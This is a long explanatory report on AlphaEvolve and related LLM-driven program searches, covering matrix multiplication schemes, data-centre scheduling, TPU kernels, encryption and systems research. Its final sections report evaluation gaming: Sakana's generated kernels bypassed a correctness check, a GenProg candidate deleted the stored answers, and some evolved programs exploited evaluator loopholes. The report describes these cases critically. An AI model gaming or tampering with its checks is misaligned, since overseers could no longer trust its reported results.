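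The AlphaEvolve team ran each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results over all the targets in the task. Every weaker version did worse than the full system, and the team concluded that each part contributed significantly. They published the results as curves of a combined score, without a table of numbers, so it's hard to tell how many multiplications each part saved or how many spheres it added.

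The comparison without evolution is also rather easy to beat. It never shows the model a better program than the original, so it tests whether building on earlier successes helps. A simple loop that kept only the best program so far would also build on earlier successes, without islands or MAP-Elites. Novikov and colleagues did not test such a loop, nor did they test AlphaEvolve without the staged evaluation, the extra scores or the model-written grades. Other researchers later tested simpler loops, often with open reimplementations of AlphaEvolve.

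### Davis's objections

In June 2025, Davis welcomed the range of problems AlphaEvolve had improved on but objected to how little the team had disclosed. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and finding good ones might take a lot of experience and experimentation. Nobody outside Google could tell how well it worked with the default settings. He asked the team to publish how much human time, how many attempts with different settings and how much computing power each result took, including the failures. The team had named the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the record, but not the 37 or more on which it didn't.

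The November 2025 paper by Georgiev and colleagues covers 67 problems and includes the failures, even on problems the team tried only briefly. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. On one problem, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the record much sooner than runs with two, but made more calls to the model in total.

The team also acknowledged that results depended heavily on the user. Its members got better at writing prompts with practice, and experts on a problem always got much better results than non-experts. When asked to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the team gave it code for a known construction, the Singer difference sets.

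Bäuerle and colleagues' account suggests that the few hours of preparation were only part of the work. Before the outside study, experts at Google had spent many months learning how to phrase problems so that AlphaEvolve could solve them. The 11 mathematicians then ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each, and could ask the development team for advice. One of them wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search stalled, and the team thought the score gave too little indication of progress. The mathematician asked about giving partial credit, perhaps for cutting most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team then suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

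A commentator in InfoQ (2026) argues that the language models get too much credit in the publicity, because nearly all the published results depended on very well-designed environments. Evidence from Google's researchers largely supports this, though it doesn't show that the models matter little. The researchers' publications still don't report the total human time and computing power used to produce the May 2025 results.

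### Models and access in 2026

Outsiders can now use AlphaEvolve themselves, so they no longer have to rely on Google's account alone. Google began a private preview for companies in 2025 and opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Customers need a Gemini Enterprise licence. Google runs the models and the database, while customers run the evaluator on their own machines and send back the scores.

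Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists six models: Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gemini 4 Argon, three versions of Gemini Flash (3.5, 3.7 and 3.8) and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experiment can combine at most two of them, in proportions the user sets. If the user doesn't choose, experiments created from 29 September 2026 use Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those created from 26 October use Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone repeating an experiment under the same conditions therefore has to name the model.

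The default budget is 100 programs, far below the thousands that Novikov and colleagues had in mind, but users can raise it to 100,000. By default, the prompt includes the problem description and only the marked blocks of code. Google recommends adding the rest of the program for complex tasks. It also advises users to test the evaluator on deliberately broken programs before starting, stop any candidate that runs for more than 30 minutes, and reject code that uses certain commands, such as Python's `eval` and `exec`.

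## 2025–2026: multiplying small matrices

AlphaEvolve's scheme for 4 × 4 matrices uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the usual 49. The figure of 49 follows from an algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices A and B combines each row of A with each column of B. The top-right entry of the product, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight, plus four additions. Strassen needed only seven multiplications:

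| Products | Entries of the result |
|---|---|
| p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ |
| p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ |
| p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ |
| p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

For the top-right entry, p₃ + p₅ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is correct.

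Strassen's method takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it doesn't help when the entries are single numbers. But the order of multiplication matters for matrices, and the formulas still work when the entries are themselves matrices because every product keeps the a-part on the left and the b-part on the right. Multiplying large matrices takes much more work than adding them, so avoiding one multiplication in eight is worth the extra additions.

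A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices using seven block products, each taking seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. Applying the method recursively to n × n matrices takes about n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807 multiplications instead of n³. A 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications lowers the exponent to log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five rounds of the 4 × 4 scheme, the count falls from about 282 million to 255 million, compared with 1.07 billion for the ordinary method.

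### From multiplication schemes to tensors

The three-dimensional table, or *tensor*, that describes matrix multiplication has a cell for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. The cell contains 1 if the product of the entries of A and B is one of the terms added to get that entry of the result, and 0 otherwise. For example, the cell for a₁₁, b₁₂ and c₁₂ contains 1. The table for 2 × 2 matrices has 64 cells, eight of which contain 1. The table for 4 × 4 matrices has 4,096 cells, 64 of which contain 1.

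Each multiplication in a scheme produces a table of the same shape. Strassen adds p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) to both c₁₂ and c₂₂, so its table has four non-zero cells. Only the cell for a₁₁, b₁₂ and c₁₂ is wanted, and the tables of the other products cancel the remaining three. Tables like this are *rank-one* tensors, which means that every cell has the form

Tᵢⱼₖ = uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ

The numbers u and v are the weights for combining the entries of A and B before multiplying, and w determines which entries of AB the product contributes to. A scheme with r multiplications is correct exactly when its r rank-one tables add up to the target table. The smallest possible r is the *tensor rank*. Nobody knows it even for 3 × 3 matrices, for which the best known scheme has 23 multiplications.

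DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for such sums into a game. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains that a neural network subtracted rank-one tables from the target one at a time until only zeros remained, and earned a reward for using fewer steps. It found a 4 × 4 scheme with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A leftover 2 in a cell counts as 0 there but makes the answer wrong for ordinary numbers. According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that it couldn't extend AlphaTensor to other problems.

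### The program that AlphaEvolve evolved

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication schemes, not the schemes themselves. The starting program was a standard numerical method that fills the rank-one tables with random numbers, measures how far their sum is from the target, and repeatedly adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. For a 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications, it has to set 2,304 complex numbers so that all 4,096 cells of the sum match the target.

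Novikov and colleagues published an example of the changes, which took 15 mutations:

- *Noise.* The program adds small random amounts to the numbers after each step and to the target, and sometimes replaces numbers at random. This helps it to leave dead ends.
- *A penalty for non-integers.* Numbers far from a whole or half number add to the error, and this penalty gains weight during the run.
- *Cyclic clipping.* A limit on the size of the numbers tightens and relaxes every 2,000 steps. Numbers above it keep only a tenth of the excess, so with a limit of 1, the value 3 becomes 1.2.
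- *A penalty for large values.* This keeps the numbers from growing without bound.

The changes also raised the number of settings that the search varies at random from two to 13.

The evaluator ran each program on several matrix sizes, from many random starts. For each size, it recorded the lowest number of multiplications reached and the share of starts that reached it. Because the number of multiplications is always a whole number, the share helps distinguish programs with the same best result. A program that reaches 49 multiplications from 10% of its starts is better than one that does so from 5%.

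### Rounding and the exact check

A scheme with a small error may still be incorrect, because some tensors can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a sum of too few tables even though no exact sum of that length exists. The evaluator therefore rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer and tested the rounded scheme. Each product uᵢvⱼwₖ is then a multiple of 1/8, which a computer stores exactly, so comparing the sum with the target involves no rounding error. Anyone can repeat this check on the published schemes.

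Rounding also makes the evaluator reject some valid schemes. A known scheme for multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 9 matrix uses the square root of 161. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) proves that this scheme has no equivalent with only rational coefficients, so a search that rounds coefficients to multiples of one half can't find it or any equivalent.

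AlphaEvolve improved on the figures that Novikov and colleagues listed as the best known for 14 sizes, including these five. (The size 2×4×5 means a 2 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 5 matrix.)

| Size | Best known, as listed | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×4×6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 |

For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the known counts of 23 and 93 multiplications. Its 14 improvements are not all independent. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue, describes the 96-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 × 8 as two uses of the 48-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4. Most results, including the one for 4 × 4, came from a simple starting program, but for some sizes the team got better results by adding its own ideas to the starting code.

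### Additions, rounding errors and speed

The exact check establishes that a scheme is correct and how many multiplications it uses. The number of additions is not scored, and AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 scheme uses many. The ordinary method for 4 × 4 matrices takes 48 additions, and Strassen's method applied twice takes 198. In *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a user of the MaplePrimes forum counted 1,264 in AlphaEvolve's scheme before any optimisation. Some researchers try to reduce the number of additions separately. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026), for example, cites a 3 × 3 scheme that keeps the 23 multiplications but needs only 60 additions.

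Numerical stability is another unscored property. Computers round most results slightly, and fast schemes can magnify these errors by adding and subtracting large intermediate values. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) compares several schemes by how fast the guaranteed error bound grows with n. *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives the operation counts for the two older methods. One is Shmuel Winograd's variant of Strassen's method, which uses 15 additions instead of 18.

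| Scheme | Total operations, roughly | Limit on the error grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd's variant | 6n^2.807 | n^4.170 |
| Strassen | 7n^2.807 | n^3.585 |
| 48 multiplications, 2025 version | 8.19n^2.792 | n^4.085 |
| 48 multiplications, 2026 version | 9.88n^2.792 | n^3.605 |

The last two schemes are equivalent under a change of coordinates, so an evaluator that counts multiplications would give them the same score. But for matrices with 1,024 rows, the older version's error bound is about 28 times as high. The table measures the input matrices by their largest entry, which slightly favours Strassen. If the bound depends on the sum of the squared entries instead, the 2026 version does best, with an exponent of 2.335 against Strassen's 2.772. The 2026 version was also more accurate than earlier fast schemes in tests on random matrices.

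Google DeepMind announced "faster matrix multiplication algorithms", but the evaluator never timed a scheme. A further change of coordinates lowers the factor in front of n^2.792 to 7. Even then, by these formulas, the scheme does fewer operations than Winograd's variant only for matrices with more than about 32,000 rows. Actual speed also depends on memory and on the chip. (AlphaEvolve's work on Google's matrix-multiplication software was a separate project, which did measure running time.)

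### Davis's objection and the version without complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 scheme used complex numbers, even for multiplying real matrices. Davis pointed out in June 2025 that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the scheme's 48 multiplications amounted to between 50 real ones, if only one was complex, and 144, if all were. He doubted that the result had much practical value or theoretical interest, though he noted that he was not an expert.

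The objection was serious for real matrices of any practical size. The multiplication count rises by at most a factor of three, so the exponent of 2.792 would still hold. But if all 48 multiplications were complex, the matrices would need about 10³² rows before the lower exponent made up for that factor.

The answer came within the month. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, converted the scheme to rational numbers. They used the fact that for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

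(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Applying a scheme to the transformed matrices and then undoing the transformation gives another correct scheme with the same number of multiplications. The task was to choose U, V and W so that the complex numbers disappeared.

The symmetry of AlphaEvolve's scheme made this manageable. Its 48 tables fall into families of 16 and 32, and a group of 32 symmetries generates each family from a single member. Dumas and colleagues therefore only had to find coordinates in which two tables and four basic symmetries became rational. They also converted the 63-multiplication scheme for 3×4×7. Davis's objection was correct about the published schemes but does not apply to the converted ones.

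Moran and colleagues later turned this into a general test, which either converts a complex scheme to a rational one or proves that no equivalent rational scheme exists. They also proved that AlphaEvolve's scheme has no equivalent with only whole-number coefficients. It needs fractions such as 1/2, so it doesn't work modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme remains the better result.

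### Earlier methods with 48 multiplications

A method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers already existed, as the mathematics blog cp4space (2022) pointed out. It is also due to Winograd and relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

This replaces two multiplications with three, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of A and y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so the method can compute these products once and reuse them. Each of the 16 entries of the result then takes two new multiplications, for a total of 32. The four rows and four columns take two each, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

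The identity requires y₂x₂ to equal x₂y₂, which holds for numbers but generally fails for matrices. Winograd's method therefore can't multiply blocks and doesn't improve the exponent. The method also multiplies entries of A by each other, so it isn't a sum of rank-one tables, and the tensor-rank record stayed at 49.

Novikov and colleagues claimed the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method "in this setting", and mentioned the other methods in a footnote. Davis noted that many write-ups emphasised the drop from Strassen's 49 multiplications to 48. A reader who wasn't told that the method must also work on blocks could easily conclude that nobody had ever multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications.

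Even with that condition, the claim to be first is doubtful. In *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations*, submitted 14 months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Kaporin (2024) reported schemes with 48 multiplications for 4×4×4 and 32 for 2×4×5. He rewrote the equations for a correct scheme with several times fewer unknowns, then solved them numerically, without a language model. The check he cites for the 48-multiplication scheme confirmed it only to within rounding error, whereas AlphaEvolve's check was exact. The two schemes also differ mathematically: Moran and colleagues proved that no change of coordinates makes Kaporin's scheme real, while AlphaEvolve's has a rational version.

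### Flip graphs and the records in 2026

Many later records come from *flip graphs*, another method that uses no language model. The search starts from a correct scheme and changes two multiplications at a time. Suppose a scheme adds the product XY to entry c of the result and XY′ to entry c′. A flip replaces XY′ with X(Y′ − Y) and adds XY to both entries. Entry c′ then receives XY + X(Y′ − Y), which is still XY′.

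A flip doesn't change the number of multiplications, but a long random series of flips may produce two identical factors that let the search merge two products into one. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) describes the "plus" move in later versions, which adds a multiplication to escape dead ends. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026) formally defines both moves. Each move preserves correctness, so the search doesn't have to round anything or reject invalid schemes. The search usually works modulo 2 for speed, then tries to convert its results to ordinary integers.

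*Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) extends the search across matrix sizes. Runs that started from AlphaEvolve's schemes for 2×4×7 and 4×4×5 matched its 54 multiplications for 3×4×6. For 3×4×7, the search reduced the count from 66 to 64, one more than AlphaEvolve's 63. AlphaEvolve's schemes for 3×4×7 and 4×4×4 were not among the starting points, probably because they require division by 2, which is impossible modulo 2.

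*Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports improvements for 79 sizes up to 16×16×16, from searches on a laptop and other ordinary computers. A 20-core workstation typically ran for a week at a time and found one to five improvements a day. One of the new schemes, for 4×4×10, has a better exponent than Strassen's, which means it must use at most 115 multiplications.

The number of multiplications doesn't always determine the exponent. In *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026) used special features of a known 6 × 6 scheme to lower its exponent from 2.8075 to 2.8019, which is still higher than the 4 × 4 scheme's 2.7925. All these exponents are far above the theoretical record of about 2.371, which comes from methods that would save time only on astronomically large matrices.

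The record for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers was still 48 multiplications in August 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* listed finding a scheme with 47 as an unsolved problem. Some of AlphaTensor's results have not been overtaken. In September 2025, the University of Lille catalogue still credited it with the 76-multiplication scheme for 4×5×5.

### Whether anyone can explain the results

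The search program is readable. Its changes are mostly familiar techniques from numerical optimisation, and nearly all have comments, though some are misleading. One comment describes "gradient noise", but the code adds the noise to the numbers in the tables, just as the next block of code does. The penalty for distance from a half-integer counts only the smaller of the deviations in a number's real and imaginary parts. This penalty is therefore zero for 0.5 + 0.3i, although a separate penalty for non-integers still applies.

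Nobody has explained why this combination works. The published ablations removed parts of AlphaEvolve, not individual changes to the evolved program, so they don't show whether the search needed the clipping, the noise or most of the 13 settings. A programmer could run the program on a new matrix size but would have little basis for predicting success.

The scheme it found is better understood. It is hard to interpret as a list of 2,304 numbers, but Dumas and colleagues reduced it to two tables and a set of symmetries that generate the rest. They used that description to find the version without complex numbers, but it is still only a partial explanation. They write that the origin of such symmetries remains unclear, and the proof that the 48 tables add up to the right tensor is a calculation that doesn't explain why 48 are enough.

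## 2025–2026: scheduling, kernels and other software

Data-centre software, unlike a scheme for multiplying matrices, has to keep working on new jobs and data, so its score in a search is nearly always a proxy for how well it will work in use. Google applied AlphaEvolve to its own software before announcing the system, and researchers elsewhere have since tried similar searches. Some of these searches produced programs whose high scores were weak evidence that they would work well in use.

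### Google's scheduling rule

Borg, the program that manages Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine. Each job needs CPU capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its CPUs are idle, it can't take any more jobs and the idle CPUs are stranded. Assigning the jobs is a form of bin packing in which every bin has two capacities.

Borg first works out which machines can run a job. A scoring function then ranks them, and the job goes to the highest-ranked one, subject to some other objectives. AlphaEvolve rewrote only the scoring function, starting from the one already in use. A bad candidate could therefore waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine without room for it.

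Novikov and colleagues print the evolved function in full. If c is the share of a machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it.

| Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
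| 16 | 8 GB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 |
| 8 | 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |

The job goes to the third machine. The first two terms, c + m, favour machines with more free CPUs and memory. The other two, m/c + c/m, penalise imbalance. Their sum is smallest when c equals m, that is, when the machine's free CPUs and free memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The second machine has the most free CPUs, but the job would leave it with 14 CPUs and only 4 GB. Another job of the same kind would use up the memory and strand 12 CPUs.

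The penalty for imbalance can outweigh everything else in the score. A perfectly balanced machine scores at least −4, even if the job fills it completely. When one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the ratio terms alone add up to more than 4, so any balanced machine with room for the job scores higher. Unlike FunSearch's short bin-packing rule, this one works in any units because c and m are fractions.

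Any programmer can read these few lines, but the variable names are misleading. The code calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, though a residual is normally what is left over. The actual leftovers are 0.5 and 0.5 on the first machine and 0.75 and 0.75 on the third. The rule gives higher scores to machines with more room, but someone who put the leftovers into the formula would get −3 for the first machine and −3.5 for the third, and would conclude that it favors tight fits.

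The team scored the candidates with a simulator of Google's data centres, based on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. To check that the winning rule generalised, they tested it on recent data that the search had not used. The rule beat the one then in production, and Google deployed it in all its data centres. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers otherwise stranded capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's total computing resources.

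Google considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make these decisions. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the comparison.

The formula makes clear why the rule avoids imbalance, but not why it favors emptier machines. Best fit instead places each job on the fullest machine that can hold it, which keeps large gaps free for large jobs. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads but don't say which feature of those workloads makes emptier machines the better choice. Another company could therefore read the rule easily and still not know whether to adopt it.

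### Tiling, a circuit and compiled code

A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a specialised chip. Google trains Gemini on its own AI chips, called TPUs. One kernel used in the training multiplies large matrices tile by tile, so that the chip spends less time waiting for data. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what the compiler does with the code. Experts had written a heuristic for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve evolved a replacement.

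The score was the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half to test the result. There was little risk of false acceptance, because the tile size affects how the chip divides up the work but not what it calculates. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time.

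Google used AlphaEvolve to look for ways to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. Starting from Verilog code that engineers had already optimised heavily, AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, the software that later turns Verilog into logic gates independently found the same saving, so the change may not have improved the finished chip. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved.

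The last target was FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention operation, which is central to most language models. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code that was already optimised and was in a format meant for debugging. It made the kernel 32% faster for one heavily used model on GPUs, and made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original code's output on random inputs. This test can miss rare inputs on which the two differ, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

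All these figures come from Google. The 0.7% and the 1% are the most informative, because they measure the effect on a whole system rather than one part. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements, because they have neither Google's workloads nor the heuristics that AlphaEvolve replaced.

### Encryption on TPUs

In 2026, Google researchers described another use of AlphaEvolve in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital could have an outside company analyse its records without revealing them. Calculating with encrypted data takes hundreds to many thousands of times as much work as calculating with unencrypted data, so speed is important.

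The search started from well-optimised expert code in two libraries and ran for 24 hours on 100 TPUs. It cut the time for bootstrapping, the central operation in one encryption scheme, from 10 milliseconds to 4. In the other scheme, it made rotation 1.31 times as fast and multiplication 1.18 times as fast.

The researchers traced the gain to three changes in the main step of bootstrapping. AlphaEvolve unrolled a loop so that eight repetitions could share values that the old code had loaded each time. It also split a large block of data in two, so the chip could load one part while working on the other. The biggest gain came from deleting a conversion to 8-bit integers, which cut the time from 6.3 milliseconds to about 3.5. The numbers run from 0 to 255, and the 16-bit format they were already in can represent all of these exactly. These changes count as explained in the sense used in this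 report, because an engineer can say why each one saves time and when it would not. For example, the loop change helped because the shared values fitted into the chip's own memory.

A search that scored only speed could make a program faster by weakening its encryption, so the researchers made security a requirement. The evaluator rejected any change to the settings that lowered security below the usual 128-bit standard, and it ran long calculations to catch settings that might make decryption fail.

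To test correctness, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. For the second scheme, it used a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known outputs. These tests don't prove that the new program always behaves like the old one, so a programmer reviews the best program before merging it into the library. The researchers say that automatically proving such code equivalent is an unsolved problem. Side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a program takes to run, are one reason they began with homomorphic encryption, where the program handles only encrypted data.

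### Eleven problems in computer systems

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that research on computer systems suits this method unusually well because ideas can be tested reliably. Researchers can run a new scheduler or load balancer on recorded workloads and measure the result. The Berkeley team tried eleven problems, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, and describes four case studies in detail.

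| Problem | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs on cheap cloud machines | Best published policy | 7% greater savings on average, 16.7% at most |
| Spreading parts of an AI model over GPUs | A private company's code | Same balance, found in 3.7 ms instead of 19.6 ms |
| Reordering tables for a language model | Published algorithm | Similar reuse of earlier work, about 3 times as fast |
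| Ordering database transactions as they arrive | Published algorithm | The same algorithm |
| Ordering them in advance | The same published algorithm | 34% less total time |

Each search took at most five hours and cost less than $20, not counting the hours or days people spent preparing the problem. The paper reports some of its results inconsistently. Its summary table gives the second speed-up as twofold instead of fivefold, and the last gain as 20%. Two of the other tasks went less well. The evolved program for moving data between clouds only matched the published cost, and the one for compressing a model gave clearly worse accuracy than the baseline.

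#### Cheap machines and deadlines

Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any moment. Each move to a new machine requires set-up time. The task is to finish a job before its deadline as cheaply as possible.

The best published policy, Uniform Progress, keeps the job on a steady schedule. A job that needs 10 hours of work and is due in 20 should complete half an hour of work every hour. If the job falls behind, the policy takes any available spot machine, even one that will soon disappear, and the job can lose more time in switching than it gains. The evolved policy tracks how stable the supply of spot machines has been recently, and waits if the job has time to spare and the supply looks unreliable.

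The evaluator rejected every policy that missed a deadline, which dealt with the most obvious kind of false acceptance. To avoid a narrow test, the team used only 30% of the recorded workloads in the search, then measured the final policy on the full set. The full set presumably includes that 30%, so the gain on entirely new workloads may be somewhat smaller than the measured gain.

#### Dealing out the experts

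Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. The experts run on different GPUs. When some experts are used more than others, a program has to redistribute them so that no GPU is overloaded.

The starting code went through the experts one by one and took 540 milliseconds. The evolved program ranks them by load and assigns them to GPUs in a zigzag order. For example, if eight experts with loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are assigned to four GPUs in the same order twice, the first GPU gets 8 + 4 = 12 and the last gets 5 + 1 = 6. Reversing the order in the second round gives every GPU 9. The private company's code used the same method, but because that code had never been public, Cheng and colleagues think it very unlikely that it was in the language model's training data.

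#### A score with the wrong weights

In the third problem, a database query sends every row of a table to a language model. If a row begins with the same text as the row before it, the model can reuse part of its earlier work. The program reorders rows and columns to increase this reuse. The evaluator combined h, the proportion of text reused, with t, the time the reordering takes:

score = 0.5·h + 0.5 / (1 + t)

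If t is in seconds, cutting the time from three seconds to one adds 0.125 to the score, the same as raising the reuse by 25 percentage points. On a large table, the extra reuse would probably save far more than two seconds. The score doesn't measure the total cost of the query, which is what the user cares about. Early on, the search did trade reuse for speed. By iteration 32 it had found a faster rule that grouped matching rows less well, but later changes recovered the loss.

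#### An algorithm the model may have remembered

The fourth problem involves novelty, which was also unscored. Database transactions that touch the same data conflict with each other, so their order affects how long the batch takes. Starting from a random order, OpenEvolve arrived at the best published algorithm for transactions that can't be reordered once they have run. Cheng and colleagues say that the paper describing it was probably in the language model's training data. The evaluator measured only the length of the schedule, so its scores couldn't distinguish a new algorithm from one reproduced from the training data.

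In response, they tried a version of the problem for which they knew of no published solution, where the program sees the whole batch of transactions in advance. The search found a method that sorts the transactions, tries each one in every position and then tests random swaps. This reduces the worry that the model was recalling a published solution. But the 34% gain over the published algorithm is not a like-for-like comparison, because that algorithm has to work quickly and without knowing exactly what each transaction will do.

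#### The team's advice on evaluators

Cheng and colleagues sort the failures they saw into three kinds: programs that don't run, searches that get stuck, and finished programs that are flawed or no better than the baseline. The last group includes false acceptances, such as programs that ignored a constraint or exploited a loophole in the evaluator.

They regard their results as a lower bound on what these systems can do, since different students ran the searches without much tuning. The limited tuning is a reasonable basis for that view, but outside the single-region spot-instance study, the search and the final measurement appear to use the same workloads, which can make the figures too high for new workloads.

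The team repeated ten of the problems with newer models for *Let the Barbarians In*, a post published by SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The team names flawed evaluators as the main cause of flawed solutions. They advise researchers to define the problem rigorously and to give the model enough feedback to guide it, but not so much that it fits its program to particular test cases. For example, if the feedback shows exactly when a policy failed in one recorded workload, the model can add a line of code for that moment and improve the score without improving the policy.

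They also suggest testing in stages, as AlphaEvolve can. To weigh trade-offs such as reuse against speed, they propose learning the weights from the solutions that researchers accept or reject. This might avoid some badly chosen weights, though the learned preferences would be one more proxy.

The post describes where the approach doesn't work yet. The approach needs an evaluator that can rank solutions unambiguously, which rules out many database query rewrites, because no general method can decide whether two queries always return the same answer. Changes that span several cooperating programs are still difficult, and tests that take hours on a GPU cost too much.

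A popular expert needs several copies, and the program has to decide how many each expert gets. In one of the new results, a search with GEPA, another open-source system, produced the method that Alexander Hamilton proposed in the 18th century for dividing seats in Congress among the states. If three experts are entitled to 2.6, 1.3 and 1.1 copies out of five, each first gets the whole-number part of its share, which uses up four copies. The fifth goes to the first expert, which has the largest remainder. According to the post, this contributed to a thirteenfold speed-up over the best earlier program, although its list of results gives a fivefold speed-up.

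### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known false acceptance in this field came from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. The system translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into low-level code, then searched for faster versions and combined the best ones. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's own.

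People outside Sakana tested the kernels and could not confirm the speed-ups. By 24 February, Sakana had admitted the problem in a statement, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes in an update. A flaw in the evaluation code had allowed some kernels to bypass the correctness check, so they could score highly for speed without producing the right answers.

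The programs could interfere with their own evaluation, as in the GenProg run where a candidate deleted the stored answers. The size of the gains might have been a warning. A tenfold improvement over a widely used and heavily optimised library is possible for an unusual operation, but a broken test is often more likely.

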